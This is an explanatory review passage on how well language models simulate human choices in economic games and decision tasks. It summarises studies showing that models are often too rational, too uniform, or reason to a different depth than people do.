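A simulator that gets people's average behavior right but its spread wrong can lead to a poor choice of strategy. Suppose that in an ultimatum game over 10 coins, half of responders accept any positive offer and the other half accept only 5 coins or more. The average minimum is 3. A simulator in which everyone accepts 3 coins or more matches this average, and a proposer who uses it to find the best offer will offer 3 and expect to keep 7. But only half of real responders will accept, so the proposer will earn 3.5 coins on average. Offering 1 coin would earn 4.5 on average, and offering 5 would earn 5.

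A model can also match people's average choice but react differently to events. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and two models choose between two options 100 times. In one game, the safe option always gave 0 points, and the risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10, an average loss of 0.1. People chose the risky option 71% of the time. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the game's history, so they were further from the best strategy than people were.

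Right after a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option, but one round later they chose it nearly as often as usual. People were most likely to take the risk three rounds after a loss, then gradually became more cautious, as if another loss were due. The models therefore wrongly predict when people are most willing to take a risk.

### Expecting people to be rational

Language models often simulate people as more rational than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from 2024 could predict 9,831 choices people made between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher expected payoff". For people's actual choices, the correlation was 0.48. The results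 were similar when GPT-4o had to choose as if it were a participant.

People tend to choose the better gamble, so reasoning can improve a model's predictions in one way while making them worse in another. With GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. Models that reasoned tended to give the same answer every time they saw a problem, while people were divided. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

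People make a similar mistake about one another. In an earlier study, participants ranked 47 choices that someone had made between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model in which the chooser is rational apart from some random error. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants'.

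A simulated person who is too rational may seem convincing because people also expect others to be rational. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so their results don't show whether people would have overestimated others' rationality as much as the models did.

### Two-thirds of the average, again

In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, Nagel's students guessed 36.7 on average. The best guess would have been about 24.5, and the equilibrium was 0. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) told five models that they were playing against students like these and had the same skills and knowledge as those students, then collected 50 guesses from each model.

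| Player | Average guess |
|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 |

None of the models guessed like the students. The two GPT models came close to the best guess against the students, while Llama came close to the equilibrium guess, which would have lost.

Wording mattered too. When the researchers described the same game in different words, GPT-4o mini's average rose to 33.5 and Gemini's fell to 7.5.

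Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of different sizes. The smallest model's guesses averaged 53.0 and the largest's averaged 17.7. Two mid-sized models averaged 38.7 and 34.1, close to the students' average. This similarity is weak evidence that they play like students, because guesses may pass the human average as models improve from bad guesses to good ones.

With only two players, 0 is a best guess because the lower number always wins. Yet against first-year students, the five main models guessed between 18.7 and 26.0 on average. In a 2008 experiment, only 10% of students chose 0, so the models made the same mistake as most of the students.

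Other studies find that models reason less deeply than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, models playing the guessing game took at most about one step of reasoning. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports on a game in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20. Each player receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. People typically take three steps of reasoning and ask for 17, but models typically took one step. Larger models weren't reliably more human-like.

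A model's choices can also match neither what people do nor what they optimally should do. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo reviews 15 studies of strategic games and conjectures that models often play famous games close to the theoretical solution because that solution appears in their training text.

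People also have to predict what models will do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three. The students guessed 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18 on average. Much of the difference came from students with strong strategic reasoning, who switched to 0. Those who chose 0 said they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

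Both models, which were already old versions, actually guessed 50. Any lower guess beats two guesses of 50, so the students' mistake did not hurt them as long as they guessed below 50.

### Negotiations that end the same way

Andric tested models as samplers in a longer interaction. Five agents, each controlled by a language model, negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns. In one scenario, they had to decide who would lose power first in an electricity emergency. On each turn, one agent could support a proposal, oppose it, concede, make a counter-offer or leave. An authority would settle anything they hadn't agreed on by the end.

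When the agents kept no structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. These included all 135 negotiations that used the developers' reasoning modes, which let a model think privately before it answers, and 179 of the 180 that did not.

Reasoning did change how negotiations proceeded for some models. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek's agents used a mix of moves and softened their positions in 93% of negotiations, and no two negotiations followed the same path. Every negotiation still ended the same way, but a researcher who checked only for variety might have approved this simulation. GPT-5.2's agents, by contrast, made a counter-offer on every turn.

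The models reached agreement in 141 of 180 negotiations when each agent kept a short private notebook of its own and the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its view of its opponents and the open issues. Giving the agents a ready-made summary didn't help, and neither did letting them think freely in private.

Andric also tried simple scripted agents under the same rules in one of the scenarios. Agents that conceded more as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 negotiations. Agents that never conceded always failed to agree, as did agents that conceded only after someone else had.

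This is good evidence that varied behaviour during a simulation doesn't guarantee a realistic range of endings. It doesn't show how far the models were from people, because no human group negotiated the same cases. Andric compares the results with human records from other settings. For example, American agencies that negotiate new rules with the affected parties reach full consensus in about a third of cases. But people might also hold out when an authority is going to decide anyway, and the test for agreement was fairly strict, requiring either concessions from at least two parties near the end or almost unanimous support. It would be surprising if human groups failed 314 times out of 315, but nobody has checked. It is also unclear whether the notebook makes the endings more realistic, since most of the negotiations that used it ended in compromise, which may be just as unrealistic.

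The experiment also doesn't show that the models were good solvers. The scenarios gave no numerical payoffs, so there was no best strategy to compare the models' choices with. An agent that makes counter-offers until time runs out may be serving its own side badly.

### When reasoning makes a model more like people

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which extra reasoning did make models more human-like. Players could press four buttons, each of which showed red or green. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to say which button was different. People were right about 61% of the time, and a perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time.

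The researchers fitted the same behavioural model to people and language models. With extended reasoning, the language models weighed early and late evidence more evenly and followed it more consistently, which moved them closer to people on these measures. This may be because people already play this game close to optimally, so a model that plays better also resembles them more.

The models are only partly similar to people. People lost 1.5 percentage points by choosing the wrong buttons to press and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 points from the first kind of error and 2.9 from the second. A simulator built from such a model could predict people's success rate well and still be wrong about where they need help.

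Centaur was trained on human choices, but it performed near chance here, and its fitted measures were far from people's. Its better fit on the new experiments in the Binz study therefore doesn't guarantee a good fit on every new task.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), five models mostly did better than 360 people on three psychological tests, but they behaved differently from people. In one test, players bet on which colour of box hid a coin. People bet more when the odds were better, while two of the models bet about 90% of what they had regardless of the odds.

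Newer models may be better stand-ins for people on some questions but not others. In a working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Newer models might therefore be more useful for studying how much risk people are willing to take, and less useful for studying how people misjudge probabilities.
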